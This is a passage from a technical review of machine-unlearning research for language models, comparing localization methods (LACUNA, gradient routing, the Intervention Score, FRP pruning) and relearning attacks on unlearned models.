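Boglioni and colleagues mainly discuss the e-mail results for the 1B model, where the oracle has its clearest lead. In the other seven rows, MemFlex forgot roughly as much as the oracle or more, and SimNPO forgot more phone numbers than the oracle in both models. Knowing which weights store the data was therefore not necessary for forgetting at the level of outputs.

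The oracle did better at keeping other things intact. It still predicted every token of the details it was meant to keep, and it never lost more than 1.5 points on MMLU. MemFlex also predicted at least 96.9% of those tokens, but with much less confidence. In the 1B e-mail test, the average probability of a complete answer that should have been kept was 1.7%, against 99.9% for the oracle. SimNPO usually kept the details but damaged general ability. The 7B model lost between 25 and 31 points on MMLU, although the 1B model lost at most 3. Results on the three other ability tests are too coarse to add much. Every change is a multiple of two points, which suggests about 50 questions per test.

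In the 1B e-mail test, localization precision was 0.500 for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, 0.515 for SimNPO and 0.915 for the oracle. Results were nearly the same for the other fields and the 7B model. Boglioni and colleagues also measured AlphaEdit and MemFlex only within the parts of the model these methods can edit, and found precision no higher. The oracle scores high by design, because it can change only the storage weights. It falls short of 1 presumably because training left some of those weights unchanged, and these tie with all the untouched weights outside the region.

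### Leakage after further tuning

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the details could come back by tuning the unlearned models on other people's personal details, which the models had also memorized. They then prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people to be forgotten had a detail leak at least once. This count is strict, because a detail with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has an 87% chance of leaking at least once.

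MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a large part of the e-mail addresses in the forget set. SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. On the numerical fields (phone numbers and driver's licenses), SimNPO leaked as little as the oracle. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the 7B model, but this was an isolated result. The 7B model generally leaked less than the 1B model, and Boglioni and colleagues suspect that their attack may be too weak at that size.

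How much each method had removed before the attack explains this pattern better than precision does, at least in the 1B model. There, SimNPO had left 17.7% of the e-mail tokens but less than 2% of the tokens in either numerical field. AlphaEdit and MemFlex had left the most e-mail tokens and also leaked the most. Precision does not explain the pattern, because SimNPO's precision was about 0.515 on every field, yet it matched the oracle on numbers and not on e-mail addresses. Starting the attack from equal levels of forgetting would show whether the oracle still has an advantage.

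SimNPO and the oracle leaked the driver's license numbers of the same people. Some details may be hard to remove with any method, although very few leaked in these cases.

The attack also doesn't change the weights that store the planted data. Like the procedure that first taught the models to answer questions, it trains small adapters on the last two layers, which hold none of that data. It therefore tests whether the earlier layers still pass on a detail in a form that the last two can turn into an answer. Someone with a copy of the model could go further and retrain all of its layers. The leak counts would also be easier to interpret beside those of a model that had never seen the profiles, since some e-mail addresses can be guessed from a name.

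### Why known and random regions can still tie

The two planting experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of storage | Value vectors, 10% of the total | Single weights in MLPs and attention, 15% of those that could be masked |
| Data | Questions and answers about invented authors | Invented people's details, mixed with general text |
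| Where retained facts were learned | In all the weights | In a separate 15% |
| Loss | The same in both regions | Gradient difference for the oracle, other methods elsewhere |
| Comparison | Known region and an equal random one | Known region and methods that choose their own weights |
| Outcome | Trade-off between forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention, utility, precision and leakage |

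The difference in comparisons matters most, because Boglioni and colleagues change the loss, the number of editable weights and their location all at once when they compare the oracle with SimNPO. They report no runs of gradient difference, the oracle's loss, on a random 15% of the weights or on all of them. The oracle's good results could therefore come from its loss or from the small size of its region. Limiting SimNPO to a random 15% might also have prevented much of the 7B model's drop in MMLU score. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) later includes a random selection in runs on LACUNA's 7B model, but it uses NPO and SimNPO and selects whole columns of MLP matrices, so the control for the oracle's own loss is still missing.

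LACUNA may also favor the oracle because it stores the details to keep in weights that the oracle can't change. The oracle can still disturb those details indirectly, because every weight helps to compute the answers. In Lee and colleagues' models, the retained authors had shaped all the weights, including those in the known region, so confining training to that region didn't protect the retained information in this way.

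The two results are compatible because the tie concerns only the trade-off under the same loss, and forgetting could still last longer in the known region. LACUNA's e-mail results fit that possibility, but its results on numbers show that a method with almost no localization precision can resist the same attack equally well.

LACUNA makes it possible to test directly whether location matters for lasting removal, because 70% of the maskable weights hold no group's planted details. Researchers could run gradient difference on the forget region, on an equal number of weights drawn at random from that 70%, and on all the weights. They would stop each run at the same level of forgetting, then attack each model by retraining every layer. If the model edited in the forget region leaked less than the one edited in the random weights, that would be good evidence that location matters.

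### Reserving a place during training

Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data might do better to confine it to chosen weights from the start. Simply deleting those weights would not work in LACUNA's own models, because general text trained them too, and setting 15% of the weights to zero would probably damage everything else. Other researchers train models to work without the chosen weights.

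Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the masking that LACUNA adapts. They replace an activation $a$ with

$$m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient back. The model's output is the same for any mask $m$. Where $m$ is 1 the text can train the weights behind the activation, and where $m$ is 0 it can't train them through that activation. To make a model forget, they add extra neurons, direct what it learns from the unwanted text into them, delete them after training, and repair the model with a few steps on retained text.

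Routing has an advantage over leaving unwanted text out of training when the labels are incomplete, though leaving it out seems simpler if a developer can label it. In a small model trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues used routing to remove what the model had learned from stories about forests and trees. With partial labels, this worked better than filtering out the labeled stories. They attribute this to absorption, in which the reserved part of the model also picks up related material that nobody labeled. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the running state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate also included Oregon, Colorado and Texas.

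Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) developed this into selective gradient masking, which acts on the gradients of weights rather than those of activations. They deleted the reserved weights after training to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how much biology text each version then needed to regain the ordinary model's performance on biology. Wybitul and colleagues later used selective gradient masking to separate biology from other subjects.

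| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved weights, deleted after training | 92 million tokens |

The reserved weights held up as well as strict filtering, but training took about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues also found, in models of 8 to 64 million weights, that less unlabeled material leaked into the other weights in larger models. The masking probably has to start early. When Wybitul and colleagues applied it only in the final part of training, biology separated far better if that part covered at least 60% of the steps than if it covered 40% or less.

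*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several topics at once and to models of up to 5 billion weights. It adds a small MLP module to each layer for each sensitive topic, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on a topic always trains that topic's module, but trains the rest of the model only part of the time. A developer can then serve different users different combinations of modules from one trained model. Filtering would require a separate training run for each combination.

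Roland and colleagues score a model by the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error. In a test on children's stories, topics with their module switched on scored 0.95 on average, against 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. With the module off, one topic scored 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering. The score stays well above zero because the other stories teach most of what a model needs to predict stories on that topic. Removed topics were also harder to recover than after ordinary unlearning. But the attack used only about half a million tokens in the larger experiments, and Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

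A separate module for each source would be impractical with millions of sources. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) let sources share neurons instead. In each layer of a 1-billion-weight model, 500 neurons are active on all text, and each Wikipedia article also activates its own random 100 from a pool of 8,000. On average, two articles have 1.25 of these 100 neurons in common. An article's own neurons learn its facts first because few other articles interfere there. This leaves the 500 common neurons little to learn from that article, although no rule keeps its facts out of them.

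Ghosal and colleagues removed an article by running the model with the neurons of the most similar article instead. Facts found only in the removed article mostly disappeared, and facts that also appeared elsewhere survived, much as in a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. In a second model, the researchers treated the Harry Potter books as one source and then tried to restore knowledge of them by fine-tuning on part of the text. After NPO, the knowledge returned within 10 steps, but with the books' neurons off, the model relearned the books no faster than one that had never seen them. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks was 56.0%, against 55.5% for a standard model.

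As with run-time SAE edits, anyone who has the weights can undo this removal if they know how the model assigns neurons. Permanently zeroing an article's neurons would prevent that, but about 75,000 articles share each neuron. Deleting 100 articles this way would zero roughly 72% of the neurons in the pool.

The developer also has to define the sources before training. If a model is divided by article, the developer can remove the article about a person, but the model is designed to keep whatever other articles repeat about them. A request to delete personal data would probably cover that repeated information too.

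## Ranking parameters by the effect of the update

Most developers unlearn from models in which nobody reserved weights for particular sources, so they have to choose which weights to train. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian et al., September 2026) distinguishes the weights that hold a fact from the weights that lead to the best final model when trained with a given loss. Researchers who locate a fact and then train the weights they found assume that these are the same weights.

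### Facts stored in weights and in adapters

Qian and colleagues tested the assumption by teaching Qwen2.5-7B invented facts, putting some into the model's own weights and others into the small added matrices of a low-rank adapter (LoRA). They then used a localization score to distinguish the two kinds of facts, without using any unlearning results. The score's AUC, the measure LACUNA uses for localization precision, was 0.981.

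The next experiment used NPO to unlearn each of 36 facts twice, once by training the model's own weights and once by training an adapter. Both runs used the same batches, the same number of steps and about six million trainable parameters. Training the adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts. Unlearning worked better in the place where the fact was stored for only 17 facts (47%).

The 47% match rate is very little evidence about localization, because the adapter won almost every time. The AUC is exactly 318/324, which is consistent with 18 facts of each kind ($18\times18=324$ pairs). If the adapter had won every time, even a perfect locator would have matched the winner for only 18 of the 36 facts, and a single exception could only have changed that to 17 or 19.

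The test refutes the strict rule that developers should always unlearn a fact where the model stores it. With 18 facts of each kind, a match of 17 means the adapter won for all 18 facts held in the model's own weights. But the test doesn't cover the choice developers face more often, which is between two sets of ordinary weights. Lee and colleagues' planting experiment covered that choice, and known and random regions tied.

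The localization score and the adapter's lead had a correlation of −0.23, which is the closest figure to a test of whether the lead depended on where the fact was. With 36 facts, the 95% interval runs from about −0.52 to 0.11, so the data are consistent with no relationship or a fairly strong negative one.

The adapter may have performed better because it can change more of the model's weights. A rank-one adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains only 8,192 numbers but can change all 16.8 million entries, while training 8,192 of the original entries leaves the rest unchanged. The two methods therefore aren't equally powerful, even when each has six million trainable parameters.

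### The Intervention Score

To choose among ordinary weights, Qian and colleagues estimate what the unlearning update would do if it could change only one group of weights. In their TOFU and LACUNA experiments, a group is one neuron's value vector. Let $u$ be the direction in which the unlearning loss moves the weights at the start, so that a step of size $\eta$ takes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\eta u$. If only group $g$ can change, the step uses only that group's part of the direction, $u_g$. The prediction error $\ell_q$ on some set of text $q$ then becomes approximately

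$$\ell_q(\theta-\eta u_g)\approx \ell_q(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla_g\ell_q\cdot u_g,$$

where $\nabla_g\ell_q$ is the gradient of that error for the weights in the group. The effect of the group per unit of step size is therefore

$$e_{g,q}=-\nabla_g\ell_q\cdot u_g.$$

This is the G-effect from the earlier comparison of RMU's target layers, with the sign reversed and computed for one group at a time. A positive value means the error rises. Unlike FOM-UL's ratio of gradient lengths, it depends on whether the gradients point the same way.

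Qian and colleagues compute this effect on four kinds of text: forget text ($F$), retain text ($R$), text on other behavior worth protecting ($P$), and neutral text ($N$). The Intervention Score combines them:

$$H_g=\max(0,\,e_{g,P},\,e_{g,R}),\qquad s(g)=\frac{e_{g,F}-H_g}{\varepsilon+|e_{g,N}|}.$$

Here $H_g$ is the larger of the two predicted harms, or zero if neither is positive. The denominator lowers the score of groups that also affect neutral text, and $\varepsilon$ again prevents division by zero.

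In an invented example, group A has two weights, an update direction of $(2,1)$ and a forget gradient of $(-3,-2)$. Its forget effect is $-(2\times(-3)+1\times(-2))=8$. With a step size of 0.001, the error on forget text should rise by about 0.008. The table also lists group A's other effects and those of a second group, ignoring $\varepsilon$.

| Group | Forget | Retain | Protected | Neutral | Score |
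|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | (8 − 5)/1 = 3 |
| B | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | (4 − 0)/0.5 = 8 |

A method that used only the forget text would choose A. The Intervention Score ranks B higher because changing B should not harm retained or protected behavior. The slight improvement in retention from changing B does not raise its score.

Dividing by the neutral effect can rank a group highly even if it contributes little forgetting. A third group with a forget effect of 0.02, a neutral effect of 0.001 and no other effects would score 20 and outrank both A and B, unless $\varepsilon$ were large enough to prevent it. It would take 200 such groups to produce as much forgetting as B.

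The score also depends less on the loss than its purpose suggests. NPO's gradient is initially identical to that of gradient ascent, because the weight that later slows NPO down starts at 1. With the same retain term, the score would therefore select the same value vectors for NPO and gradient difference, although the two losses behave very differently later in training.

SimNPO differs from the start, because it weights each answer by its length and current probability. On TOFU, the sets that the score selected under NPO and SimNPO had a Jaccard overlap (shared groups divided by groups in at least one set) of about 0.143. Sets of equal size with this overlap share a quarter of their members. That is far more than expected by chance, since six million weights are only about 0.3% of the value-vector weights in Llama 3 8B, but it is low enough to make reusing one selection for another loss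 risky. Some of the difference could be noise, and selecting twice under the same loss with different samples of text would show how much.

### Localization that goes out of date

All these gradients come from the model before unlearning, and training may change which weights matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Navigating by Old Maps*, 2026) tracked such changes while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic. They repeatedly mapped each task's circuit, the connections between weight matrices that most affect the answer. The circuits changed during training, even when the model had answered every training question correctly at the start. Connections involving attention generally changed more than those involving MLPs.

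They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while changing only the matrices in the original circuit, or an equal number of random ones. Both choices did about equally well across sets of 500 to 4,000 matrices, with accuracy between 71% and 76% for the circuit and between 72% and 75% for random selection. Using the circuit from a model that had already been fine-tuned worked much better. This result supports the idea that the original circuit was out of date, but the method isn't practical because the developer would have to train the model once just to learn which matrices to train.

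The problem seems smaller for unlearning facts. Training the original circuit to unlearn hazardous biology lowered accuracy on that subject to 26.4% and left accuracy on general science questions at 45.7%, compared with 28.4% and 44.1% for training random matrices. On completing a repeated name, a task that depends on attention, the two choices differed by less than a point on both measures. Chen and colleagues conclude that localization looks effective in unlearning research because that research mostly concerns facts in MLPs, whose circuits move less. A lead of about two points is modest evidence for this, but it suggests that outdated selections should be a limited problem for Qian and colleagues, who train only MLP weights in their TOFU and LACUNA comparisons.

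In a follow-up, *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) tried to predict the later circuit. They trained Mistral-7B for one pass over 1% of the training data at 1% of the usual learning rate, then extrapolated from the resulting changes. They then trained the 20% of weights with the highest scores. The last column shows the results when they trained adapters instead and used the scores to set each adapter's size.

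| How they chose what to train | Arithmetic accuracy, single weights | Arithmetic accuracy, adapters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.8 | 76.4 |
| From the original model | 55.8 | 83.5 |
| From the model after the trial | 87.2 | 99.6 |
| By extrapolating from the trial | 98.8 | 100.0 |

Looking ahead to the update's effect helped a great deal here, but the model was learning a skill rather than losing a fact. Switching to adapters with random sizes also raised accuracy more than locating weights in the original model did. The researchers suggest that much of the adapters' advantage may come from LoRA, which fits LoRA's near-total success in the test on invented facts.

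Repeated unlearning requests are another reason to choose parameters again. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model unlearn five parts of TOFU one after another. Unlearning the earlier parts made the answers in later parts less likely before the model was trained to unlearn them. Their method therefore learns a mask for each request, so that different requests tend to change different weights. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) recomputes its mask after every training step, because the set of neurons it identified kept changing.

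### Revising the selection near the end

Qian and colleagues reconsider their selection only once. They judge models by a score $J$, which is the gain in forgetting minus the damage to everything else. On TOFU, training lasts 200 steps, and the rule works like this:

1. Train the selected value vectors for 160 steps and save the model, along with the state of the optimizer.
2. Continue for 20 steps with the same selection. Then go back to step 160 and continue for 20 steps with 1% of the selection replaced.
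3. If the replacement doesn't improve $J$ by more than a preset threshold, keep the original selection and finish training.
4. Otherwise, finish training from step 160 with 0%, 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% of the selection replaced, and keep the model with the highest $J$.

Each replacement swaps the lowest-ranked selected vectors for the highest-ranked unselected ones. With 1,000 selected vectors, the 1% option replaces the vectors ranked 991 to 1,000 with those ranked 1,001 to 1,010. The short trial adds 10% to the number of training steps, and the full comparison brings the total increase to 80%.

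The rule keeps the ranking from before training and only tests small changes around the original cutoff. Because it never recomputes the Intervention Score, it can't find a value vector that was far down the original list and has since become important.

The revised version can't have a lower $J$ than the original selection, because the original is always one of the options and the rule keeps the option with the highest $J$. With gradient difference on LACUNA, the revised selection had six wins, six ties and no losses. The wins are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, since choosing the best of five results by the same score used in the comparison would produce gains from random variation alone.

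The gains were small. With gradient difference, revision raised the average $J$ from 102.46 to 102.63, and the median gain was 0.0025. When Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds and without birth cities, the average gain was 0.01. Results with this loss varied so much between seeds that a developer would probably gain more by running the training twice and keeping the better model.

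### Random selection on TOFU

On TOFU, Qian and colleagues compared their method with ten other ways of selecting value vectors, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Their method had the higher $J$ in 19 of 20 comparisons. The table shows its lead over six of the ten.

| Other selection method | Lead with NPO | Lead with SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| FILA | 0.003 | −0.001 |
| Random | 0.005 | 0.007 |
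| Activation size | 0.041 | 0.155 |
| MemFlex | 0.095 | 0.210 |
| WAGLE | 0.136 | 0.298 |

FILA compares squared gradients on the forget and retain sets. *GRAIL* (2025) finds the weights with the largest average gradients on each set and freezes those that rank high on both. FILA, *GRAIL* and random selection all nearly tied with the Intervention Score, and random selection beat seven of the other nine methods under either loss. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that scores for value vectors do no better than chance on TOFU.

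Even the small leads over random selection are indirect estimates. Qian and colleagues added the fixed selection's lead in one set of runs to the gain from revision in another. The fixed selection led random selection by only 0.003 with NPO and 0.002 with SimNPO. The rest came from revision, and choosing by the final score contributed to that gain.

### A larger effect on LACUNA

Selection mattered more on LACUNA's 7B model. Averaged over NPO and SimNPO, $J$ was 4.19 for the Intervention Score without revision, 4.06 for MemFlex, 3.93 for a causal-effect score called Projected Causal, and 3.07 for random selection. The Intervention Score did clearly better than random selection but not clearly better than MemFlex and Projected Causal, the strongest alternatives, because the 95% intervals for its lead over each of them included zero.

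This is arguably better evidence for the paper's title than the test with adapters. Because LACUNA scatters its storage weights at random, nearly every value vector outside the last two layers has about the same share of them. Choosing certain vectors therefore can't capture many more storage weights, yet the choice clearly affected the result. However, neurons that were more active during planting may have changed more, and a good score could work because it ranks those neurons highly.

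The best method depended on the loss. Among the ten alternatives, Projected Causal ranked first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO, while FILA ranked eighth with NPO and second with SimNPO. MemFlex was more consistent, ranking second with NPO and first with SimNPO.

Qian and colleagues then compared their full method, including revision, with three strong alternatives for each loss. It won all six comparisons on average, but the alternatives had scored higher in the earlier comparison:

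| Loss | Alternative | $J$, earlier comparison | $J$, direct comparison | $J$, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | Projected Causal | 6.54 | 5.76 | 6.19 |
| NPO | MemFlex | 6.37 | 5.50 | 6.19 |
| NPO | Activation size | 6.17 | 5.35 | 6.19 |
| SimNPO | MemFlex | 1.75 | 1.27 | 1.78 |
| SimNPO | FILA | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.78 |
| SimNPO | Activation-Down | 1.59 | 1.27 | 1.78 |

Methods picked for scoring well the first time will naturally tend to score somewhat lower the second time. The direct comparison is also fairer, because all its methods use the same seeds and settings. But the alternatives' scores fell by 0.3 to 0.9 between comparisons, about as much as the full method's leads of 0.4 to 0.8. The paper also reports a score of 1.33 for the full method with NPO in its test of the revision rule, compared with 6.19 here, and doesn't explain the difference.

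### Birth cities and new seeds

With gradient difference, the full method lost its lead. Its average $J$ over all four kinds of personal detail was 102.6, lower than Projected Causal's 109.7 and the scores of four other alternatives. This was largely because of birth cities, on which all eight alternatives beat it by 5.9 to 28.5 points. On the other three kinds of detail, it usually did better than most of the alternatives.

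Birth cities differ from the other fields in two ways that could affect the scores. LACUNA's models had memorized them least well, according to Boglioni and colleagues, and they are short. Extraction strength on birth cities stayed at 67% to 69% even when the unlearned model predicted none of the tokens correctly, which fits answers of one or two tokens. Neither difference explains why the Intervention Score in particular performed badly, and with three runs per field, the size of the gap is uncertain.

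Without birth cities, the full method came first, but it led Projected Causal by only 0.014 points and won just four of the nine paired runs. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this exclusion after seeing the results, and they treat the four-field result as the main one. When they repeated the three-field comparison with new seeds, Projected Causal led by 0.86. Single runs on driver's license numbers ranged from a 17-point lead for the full method to a 10-point deficit, so nine runs are too few to tell which method is better. The gradient difference comparison doesn't include random selection, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods beats chance with that loss.

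## Relearning and comprehension tests of what remains

Most scores used to compare layers, neurons and features measure what a model outputs, but a model can stop producing something it still understands. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* suppressed SAE features specific to one language in Gemma 3, then measured how well the model could write, understand and translate that language. Suppressing a single French feature stopped the model from writing French, but it still understood French and did as well as before on MMLU.

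The researchers conclude that suppressing SAE features biases a model's output without changing what it knows. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports an earlier experiment that fits this view. In Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B, changing one SAE feature at one layer switched the output language with up to 90% success, so features like these seem to control which language the model writes in.

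The conclusion is less certain for other knowledge. A model has to choose a language for everything it writes, so it may well have a feature for that choice, but it needn't have one that controls whether it states a fact about a virus. French comprehension may also have survived because many other features support it. Suppressing more of the French features and testing comprehension again would help distinguish these explanations.

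### Output, use and storage

Suppose a model has learned that an invented author was born in Lisbon. Unlearning could have any of these results:

- The model no longer outputs the fact. It doesn't name Lisbon when asked, but it still answers that she probably grew up speaking Portuguese.
- The model no longer uses the fact. It gets the language question wrong too, but a little training on other authors brings Lisbon back.
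- The model no longer holds the fact. After the same training, it does no better on her birthplace than a model that never read about her.

Whether a developer needs to remove knowledge or only suppress it depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require removal, while suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge. They class SAE editing as suppression, along with methods that locate and prune the relevant parameters.

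Unlearning can hide a fact by training other neurons to cancel it, as it did in the random regions of Lee, Hwang and colleagues' planting experiment. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports many such cancelling neurons in Llama-3.2 after gradient-based unlearning. The researchers developed a method that discourages them. The correlation between neurons' contributions before and after retraining was 0.99 for their method, 0.87 for NPO and 0.73 for gradient ascent. Stable contributions are only weak evidence of removal, because a model that had never unlearned anything might be just as stable.

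### Separating recovery from fresh teaching

A relearning test gives the unlearned model a little more training and checks whether the forgotten knowledge returns. If the training text contains the answers, a high score may only mean that the model learned them from that text. Researchers can avoid this by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others. They also need to give the same training to a control model that never knew any of the facts.

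For example, if a model has unlearned 200 facts, researchers could train it on 100 of them and test it on the other 100.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | – |
| Unlearned | 5% | 60% |
| Never knew the facts | 5% | 15% |

The control gains 10 points with nothing to recover, perhaps by learning the answer format or which answers are common. The unlearned model gains 55, so about 45 points are recovery. As a share of what it could have recovered, this is

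$$\frac{60-15}{90-15}=0.60.$$

If the researchers had trained and tested on the same 100 facts, both models might have reached 95%, and the researchers could have distinguished them only by how fast each model learned.

The test facts also must not follow from the training facts, so Guo and colleagues rejected relearning a whole sport as a test. One can instead train on related text that contains none of the forgotten answers, as the attack on LACUNA did with other people's details. Quantization uses no training text, so it can't teach the model anything.

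Even attacks that involve no training need controls. Li, Duan and colleagues sample several answers to each cybersecurity question and count a leak if any of them picks the right option. By this measure, a model that guessed at random each time among four options would leak 94% of the questions in ten attempts, since $1-0.75^{10}=0.94$.

### Relearning after SAE methods

Muhamed and colleagues tested Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG) by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on WMDP's biology test questions for ten passes. In some runs, DSG was active during training. When DSG clamps a feature to a constant, no gradient passes back through it, which makes it harder for training to restore the model's original way of producing the answer.

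| Model attacked | DSG during training | DSG when answering | Biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | Off | Fell at first, then rose |
| Original | Off | On | Rose slowly |
| Original | On | Off | Near guessing for about six passes, then recovered |
| Original | On | On | Near guessing through the seventh pass |
| RMU | Off | Off | Rose quickly and ended above the fine-tuned original |
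| RMU | Off | On | Stayed near guessing |

These results show how long DSG kept blocking answers, not whether the model lost knowledge. DSG leaves the original weights unchanged before the attack, so the model still has all its biology knowledge. The attack also trained on the test answers, with no control model that had never known them, so recovered knowledge is hard to tell from newly learned answers. RMU ended up scoring higher than the original model, which recovery alone can't explain, because an unlearned model can hardly have kept more biology knowledge than the original.

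DSG's resistance could still be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model through an interface, because the company can keep the clamp on. However, training with DSG active moderately reduced MMLU accuracy in the later passes.

Muhamed and colleagues also repeated the attack at one-tenth the learning rate, and accuracy barely changed for any model, including the one unlearned with RMU. A weak attack can therefore make any method look robust, so testing at a single learning rate is not enough to establish that knowledge is gone.

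*CRISP*, whose method does change the weights, acknowledges that some information may remain and leaves open whether the method resists extraction. The quick recovery reported in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* suggests that much of the knowledge remains.

Neither result helps with choosing features. Muhamed and colleagues attacked only one selection of 20 features at layer 3. No study seems to have selected features by different rules or at different layers, matched the resulting models on forgetting, and then retrained them.

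### Narrow and wide weight changes

There is better evidence on whether to change a few selected weights or all of them. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, propose Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which sets 3% of the MLP weights to zero. To find weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, they compute

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j+\varepsilon},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j+\varepsilon}.$$

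Here $W_{ij}$ is a weight, and $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ are the typical sizes of its input on forget text and retain text. For example, a weight of 0.5 whose input has size 4 on forget text and 0.5 on retain text has $F=4$ and $R=0.0625$. FRP ranks the weights by $F$, $R$ and size. It then combines the ranks, subtracting a penalty for a high rank on $R$, and prunes the weights with a high combined rank.

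The idea is to make changes that later training will not undo. The gradient of a weight is proportional to its input, so training on retain text gives almost no gradient to a weight whose input is close to zero on that text. But the attack used AdamW, which weakens this protection because it rescales each weight's updates, so a small but consistent gradient can still produce an update of ordinary size. The protection also weakens if the attacker has forget text, as Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge.

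FRP was tested on TOFU with one pass of further training. The control is a model trained only on the retain authors. Lower extraction strength (ES) on the forget set is better, as is higher utility. Neuron pruning is an older method that removes whole neurons.

| Model | Method | Utility before attack | ES before attack | ES after retain text | ES after forget and retain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
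| Llama 1B | Control | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| | Gradient difference | 0.498 | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.441 |
| | NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| | RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |
| | Neuron pruning | 0.486 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.237 |
| | FRP | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.201 |
| Llama 3B | Control | 0.658 | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.082 |
| | Gradient difference | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.380 | 0.553 |
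| | NPO | 0.663 | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.281 |
| | RMU | 0.664 | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.755 |
| | Neuron pruning | 0.589 | 0.187 | 0.299 | 0.443 |
| | FRP | 0.555 | 0.093 | 0.127 | 0.195 |

In the control models, which had not previously been trained on the forget answers, ES rose by less than 0.02 even when the training text included those answers. One pass over the text therefore teaches a model very little, so RMU's rise to about 0.75 comes almost entirely from recovering earlier knowledge.

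Four of the methods had nearly equal utility in the 1B model before the attack. Of these, FRP let the model recover the least forgotten knowledge, followed by neuron pruning, NPO and gradient difference. This is good evidence that unlearning by pruning selected weights can last longer than unlearning by training all of them.

The 3B results are less favorable to FRP. After training on retain text alone, NPO and RMU scored slightly lower than FRP on ES, and they had kept far more utility. FRP was ahead only when the attacker also had the forget answers, although its theory predicts the most protection when the attacker doesn't have them.

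Some of FRP's durability may come from lasting damage to the model. After training on retain text, the 1B models unlearned with NPO and gradient difference returned to a utility of about 0.60, the same as the control's, but FRP reached only 0.53. A model that can't fully regain its ordinary abilities may also be slow to regain forgotten facts.

The comparison also changes more than the number of weights, because FRP deletes weights while NPO and RMU train them. Deletion moves the model more than 50 times as far from its original weights as training does. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues could have isolated the effect of selection by pruning a random 3% of the weights. They compared four scoring rules at that size, and all but the one FRP uses reduced utility to zero. This shows that a bad rule can ruin a model, but it doesn't compare FRP's rule with random selection.

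They tested hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in Qwen2.5-14B by training the unlearned models on retain text:

| Method | WMDP-Cyber before attack | WMDP-Cyber after attack | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | 58.1 | 78.8 |
| RMU | 47.9 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Neuron pruning | 51.5 | 51.3 | 76.4 |
| FRP | 42.9 | 41.7 | 66.8 |

The model treated with RMU regained 70% of the accuracy it had lost, while neither pruned model regained any. The neuron pruning result is more persuasive because that method lowered MMLU accuracy only slightly. But it had lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only 7 points, and even FRP left accuracy far above the 25% expected from guessing.

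Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also developed a score that predicts relearning from how closely the weight changes match $F$ rather than $R$. Across 30 unlearned models, the score's rank correlation with recovery after training on forget and retain text was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the distance the weights had moved. The score mostly distinguishes pruning from ordinary training. Among the four methods that train the model, RMU had the highest average score in both Llama models but also the most recovery.

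There seems to be no comparable relearning test for early versus late layers. The layer comparisons for RMU and KUDA measured forgetting and retention. The nearest evidence is the advantage of editing early lookup MLPs in Guo and colleagues' athlete experiments, but the edited parts there differed in function as well as layer.

### Changes along rarely used directions

Researchers can select directions in the activations instead of weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) divides activations into dominant components, along which they vary a lot, and minor components, along which they vary little. Existing methods mostly change the dominant components, and relearning easily reverses those changes. The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning, acts on the minor components and was more robust to relearning.

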